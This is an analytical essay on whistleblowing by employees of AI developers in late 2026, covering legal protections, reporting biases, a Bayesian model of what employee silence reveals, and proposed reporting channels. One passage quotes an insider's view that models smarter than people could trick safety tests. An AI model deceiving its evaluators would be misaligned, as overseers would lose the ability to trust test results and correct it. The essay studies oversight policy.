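American employees of AI developers have only patchy legal protection in late 2026. The federal law that covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees, and laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing that don't include AI risks, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is broader. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who disclose a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But late amendments narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining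 researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. It protects reports to managers and public authorities, but not to the press. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

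### Why these cases give no reporting rate

Public cases can't tell us what share of the AI employees who saw something wrong reported it, because they don't show how many saw it or how many reported it. Suppose 25 employees have told a journalist that they fear their company's strongest model. That is half of the employees with that fear if there are 50 of them, but only 1 percent if there are 2,500.

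Public cases also exclude most internal reports. If AI employees behave like the civil servants in the first federal survey, most of whom told their immediate supervisor, a typical report is a conversation with a manager that never becomes public. The manager may fix the problem, ignore it or quietly move the employee to other work. News coverage favors disputes that end in a dismissal or resignation.

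Surveying a random sample of staff at each developer would avoid this bias, but the researchers would have to decide who counts as an observer of wrongdoing. Hubinger thinks AI may kill everyone and that his company is doing its best. If a survey asked only whether employees had seen a serious danger, he would count as an observer, and his post on X might count as a report. He would probably answer no if asked whether he had seen his employer do something wrong. The two questions could give very different reporting rates at the same company.

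Such a survey would need to include former employees, since a sample of current staff would miss Coxon, Robinson and everyone OpenAI had fired. It would also have to protect people on small teams. A manager could identify a researcher from an anonymous answer that mentioned working with METR on the Hugging Face incident.

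## What do these findings imply for disclosures about catastrophic AI risk?

Employees of AI developers are probably more likely to report a safety lapse that their company can fix cheaply than a danger that comes from its main business. They will probably also face more retaliation for reporting a danger in the main business. Both predictions are inferences from research on civil servants, military staff and auditors, because there is no reliable reporting rate for AI developers. If they are right, employees' silence is not good evidence that a company is safe.

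### A wrong test and a dangerous model

Suppose two people work for the same AI developer. A tester notices that the company ran its safety tests on an earlier version of the model it is about to release. A researcher comes to believe that nobody knows how to control the next, much more powerful model, and that the company should not train it.

The tester's case resembles a real allegation. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), includes an anonymous disclosure from April 2025. Insiders alleged that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released.

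The seriousness of a feared catastrophe alone gives the researcher more reason to report, but in real cases seriousness raises reporting only modestly, and her colleagues may not agree that the danger is serious. Even the insiders who spoke to Mills disagreed about whether the control problem can be fixed. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe harm from AI is. Two people can agree that losing control of a model would be a disaster, yet one may put the chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000. A manager who doubts the researcher can therefore find respected colleagues who doubt her too.

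The tester also has better evidence, because he can show that two version numbers don't match. The researcher has experiments on today's models and an argument about a model that doesn't exist yet. Even a good test result might not settle the matter. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

A clear rule can make up for weak evidence, as the operating license did at the Millstone nuclear plant. AI developers mostly write their own rules, in documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider"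 or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an employee to show that her company broke a commitment.

Vague promises also weaken an employee's legal position. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal research institute's analysis of the California law, explains that large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and that the law protects any employee who reports a breach. When a company promises less, its employees have fewer breaches to report. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised them, without clearly saying why.

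The two cases differ most in how much the company needs the activity being reported. The company can rerun a test, but it may lose its place in the market if it doesn't train the next model. Near and Miceli's Proposition 9 therefore predicts more resistance to the researcher's concern and more retaliation against her.

How much a company depends on an activity can change. In the OpenAI case, insiders said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a proper test takes months and a rival is about to launch, even the tester's complaint threatens the business. A company might also find a substitute for releasing its best models. Mills reports that some people favor keeping those models inside the company and selling access through products for business, science and mathematics. If those products earned enough, the company would depend less on public release,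 although it would still depend on training.

### Do scarce skills protect AI researchers?

Near and Miceli expected organizations to hesitate before punishing people they need. This may protect AI researchers, because developers compete fiercely for them. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with offers like that can also afford to lose a job. A researcher who speaks out may also attract public support. AIWI reports that after Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about the risks of AI, 7,000 people signed an open letter and members of Congress made a formal inquiry.

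All of this should encourage people to report. But studies of other workplaces conflict on whether valued employees suffer less retaliation, and some disclosures may make an employee less valuable. The tester is as useful after his complaint as before, but a developer values a researcher for her work on the next model. If she says that nobody should build it, she may become much less useful to the company, however rare her skills are.

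Scarce skills also bring high pay, which gives the researcher more to lose. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A rival could offer the researcher a new job, but that helps little if she thinks the rival is just as dangerous.

Confidentiality duties are another obstacle, and they restrict the researcher more than the tester. Federal law lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. If the training run the researcher fears is lawful, she doesn't have that protection. A nondisclosure agreement can also deter her, because she can't know in advance whether a court would enforce it.

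Some employees face risks outside work too. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she is fired and can't quickly find another sponsor. Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job. According to LawAI, both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. California's law, unlike the European Union's, does not protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation.

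Staying anonymous may not protect whistleblowers from retaliation. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories containing leaks with these records and work out which employees had seen the information.

Finally, employees may expect a report to achieve nothing. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at leading developers, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, which could be small, and Koch founded AIWI. Still, the result fits the federal surveys, in which employees who saw wrongdoing but stayed silent mentioned futility far more often than fear.

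### Predictions that could fail

If research on other workplaces applies to AI developers, it leads to several predictions:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Employees report fixable lapses more often than dangers in the core business, even when they judge both equally serious | They report dangers in the core business at least as often |
| Reports of lapses mostly stay inside the company, and managers fix the problem | Employees take lapses outside just as often as other concerns, or managers act equally often on both |
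| People who challenge the core business more often resign or lose their jobs within a year | Both groups leave at similar rates, allowing for role and seniority |
| Being hard to replace protects people who report lapses more than people who challenge the core business | It protects both groups equally, or neither |
| Legal protection alone increases reports of lapses more than reports about the core business | Both kinds of report increase by the same proportion |

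In a fair test, someone would judge how much the company depends on an activity before anyone knows how managers responded. Otherwise a researcher could apply the label "fixable lapse" to every problem that managers fixed, and the second prediction could never fail. An accountant or engineer could estimate how much a fix would cost and how long it would delay a release, without knowing what happened to the person who asked for the fix.

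Researchers should also count dismissals separately from resignations, since people who resign may not have suffered any retaliation.

A single company may have too few cases for a good test, so researchers would probably have to combine data from several developers. For example, if 30 percent of people who challenge the core business leave within a year, compared with 15 percent of those who report a lapse, researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

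The public AI cases can't test these predictions, partly because they helped to suggest them. AIWI's collection seems at first to contradict the idea that companies resist change. It describes six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies, and in every case the company changed something. But several of the changes cost the company little of its main business:

- OpenAI dropped the exit terms that Kokotajlo had refused, and kept building more powerful models.
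- Google ended a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned in protest, but it had a very large search business elsewhere.
- Microsoft updated the safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained that it produced violent and sexualized pictures, and kept the product on the market.

These cases fit the predictions, but AIWI chose them from more than 70 it reviewed, and cases that led to some change may have been easier to find.

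Better data may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI and Coventry University designed for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which channels they use. Because respondents choose to take part and can skip any question, including which company they work for, the survey won't give a dependable reporting rate, but it could show which obstacles employees think matter.

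Companies will also have their own records. According to LawAI, California's law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards every quarter what employees disclosed and how the company responded. If developers let independent researchers study those records, with names removed, the researchers could compare how managers handled problems that were cheap or expensive to fix, though the records would leave out employees who stayed silent.

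### What silence shows

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding a grave problem, such as a failed safety test. If the problem exists, 20 employees know about it, and each would independently report it with a probability of 0.10. Nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. If the outsider hears no reports, how worried should she still be?

Of 200 such companies, we would expect 100 to have the problem. At each of those, the chance that all 20 employees stay silent is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. So about 12 of the companies with the problem would be silent, along with all 100 of the others. Since about 12 of these 112 silent companies have the problem, silence lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

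The result depends heavily on how willing people are to report:

| Chance that each employee reports | Chance that all 20 stay silent about a real problem | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 45% |

If each employee reports with a probability of only 0.02, the outsider learns very little from silence. The right probability for her to use is the chance that each employee would report to her in particular. Half of the employees might tell a manager while only 1 in 50 would tell a journalist, in which case silence would be strong reassurance for the board but not for the public.

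The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is unlikely. Employees of the same developer own shares in the same company, sign similar confidentiality agreements and see what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that these pressures silence everybody in half of the companies with a problem, and that each employee in the other half reports with a probability of 0.20. The average probability of reporting is still 0.10. But nobody reports at about 51 of the 100 companies with a problem, so when nobody at a company reports, the chance that it has a problem is 34 percent instead of 11 percent.

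More witnesses barely help in that situation, because when everyone is afraid of the same thing, additional silent employees add almost no information to the first. With 40 independent employees who each report with a probability of 0.10, silence would lower the chance of a problem to about 1.5 percent. Under the shared pressure, it would fall only to 33 percent, and even a thousand witnesses could not lower it further.

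Secrecy also weakens the evidence that silence provides, because fewer people know about a problem. If only 5 employees knew, and each would independently report it with a probability of 0.10, silence would lower the chance that the problem existed from 50 percent to only 37 percent.

False alarms also matter, because AI employees disagree so much about the risks. Suppose each of the 20 employees independently has a 0.10 chance of reporting a real problem and a 0.02 chance of reporting one that isn't there. If nobody reported, the chance of a problem would be 15 percent, slightly higher than without false alarms. False alarms would make a bigger difference if at least one employee reported, lowering the chance of a problem from 100 percent to 73 percent.

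Mills's two dozen sources show that employees do speak about AI risk in general. The calculation applies to specific facts that only insiders know. Internal documents are also a limited way to check those facts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if outside reviewers read staff communications, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. If reviewers find no worrying messages, the reason may therefore be the same pressures that can keep employees from complaining.

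### Will employees resist more as the stakes rise?

One argument is that employee resistance will grow as models become more powerful, because more employees will think a catastrophe is possible and incidents will give them better evidence. Speaking up may also become easier as company leaders express similar fears, since employees who want to slow down can quote them. Mills reports that Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

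But greater fear doesn't necessarily lead to more reports, because people who think reporting is futile may stay silent however great the harm. The most worried employees may also leave first. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it should stop training new models. If 15 of them resign and 2 of their 15 replacements share that view, the number of objectors falls from 30 to 17 although nobody has changed their mind.

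Researchers may also lose bargaining power as the danger grows. Mills's sources say that the companies' unreleased models have rapidly improved at AI research. If models take over more of that work, a developer will depend less on any one researcher and can more easily ignore or dismiss her.

The opposing argument is that companies will suppress dissent more as the stakes rise. Beri and Baker suggest that the stakes in AI may give wrongdoers an extra incentive to retaliate. The more valuable a model is, the more reason a company has to restrict information and trace leaks. Mills's sources complain that executives are out of touch, which suggests that warnings may already be failing to reach or persuade them.

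But suppression can backfire. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, they published a letter that drew far more attention to their views. Employees who no longer trust internal channels can also go to journalists. AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures through journalists in the year to February 2026, while the six named cases took place over many years. This comparison is rough, because AIWI selected the cases and journalists have become more interested in AI, but it doesn't suggest that dissent is disappearing.

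Both arguments may be partly right, so that more employees object but fewer give their names. Whether that slows a company down probably depends on how well the objectors can coordinate. A developer can replace one researcher who refuses to work on a model, but it may not be able to replace 50 who refuse together. Researchers can only refuse together if they find out how many of their colleagues agree, and restrictions on internal discussion would make that harder.

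### What new reporting channels would change

Many proposals aim to make retaliation less likely or less harmful. The AI whistleblower bill before Congress would bar companies from requiring employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, and the version in the defense bill would also cover contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. LawAI proposes banning contracts that waive whistleblower rights, in response to terms like those in OpenAI's old exit agreement. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with investigations.

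Penalties for retaliation have to be large enough to deter employers. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.002 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A lawsuit by the whistleblower could cost the company much more, but she would have to bring it and win.

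Protection can also depend on a judgement that is hard for employees to make. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it passes a threshold for casualties or damage in a single incident. LawAI worries that this will deter people from reporting, because nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new kind of AI risk. An employee would have to guess whether a court would consider a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths a "material" risk. Illinois has a test that is easier to apply, protecting workers who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger.

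Rewards increase the gain from reporting, but they suit the tester better than the researcher. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the company's penalty, possibly a larger share than financial regulators pay. A researcher who correctly warned about a lawful training run would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

Other proposals would make a report more likely to work. Commenting on a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, LawAI argued that handling disclosures properly might matter even more than protecting whistleblowers, and proposed a dedicated government hotline or office. Either would need enough staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people process them, or roughly 500 to 800 tips per person.

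The office that receives a disclosure would also need the power to act. LawAI says California's emergency services office has no clear authority to make a developer change its behavior, and the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. An expert official might agree with everything a researcher disclosed and still be unable to stop a training run. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful about expertise than about legal authority. They report that the attorney general's office plans to hire an AI specialist, and they think employees may otherwise take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened its own reporting channel.

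Internal reporting could lead to faster action if employees trusted the channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes that three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organization. But OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and that team would also defend the company in a dispute. Publishing the policy would let employees see who reads a report before they send one. Figures on how often reports led to changes would help them judge whether theirs would work.

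*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches human abilities, and proposes a channel that must resolve employees' concerns, not just record them. A representative would argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. Urgent warnings would go directly to the most senior officials, through a system modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the intelligence system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With a similar channel, NASA's senior officials might have learned of the engineers' objections before Challenger launched.

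She also suggests that technical staff should be able to trigger an emergency pause. This power would raise the chance of success more than any hotline could, because employees would not have to persuade a manager first. Staff with the authority to stop a practice would no longer be whistleblowers under Near and Miceli's definition. A private developer would probably resist giving them that authority over its most important product, and leaders could still punish someone who used it too often.

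Outside reviewers could make reporting easier by asking employees questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists staff interviews and informal conversations among the ways to check whether a company follows its own safety policy. An employee who answers a reviewer's question doesn't have to start a dispute, and if the reviewer interviews 20 people, managers will find it harder to tell who revealed a problem. If all 20 deny that a problem exists, that is also better evidence that there isn't one than a lack of unprompted reports, although some may still be too afraid to answer honestly.

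None of these channels would make a developer less dependent on training its next model. An industry-wide limit, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, might do that, because a company that stops training loses fewer customers to its rivals if they stop too. A limit would also give the researcher better evidence. She could report that her company had trained a larger model than the rules allowed, rather than argue that a future model will be uncontrollable.
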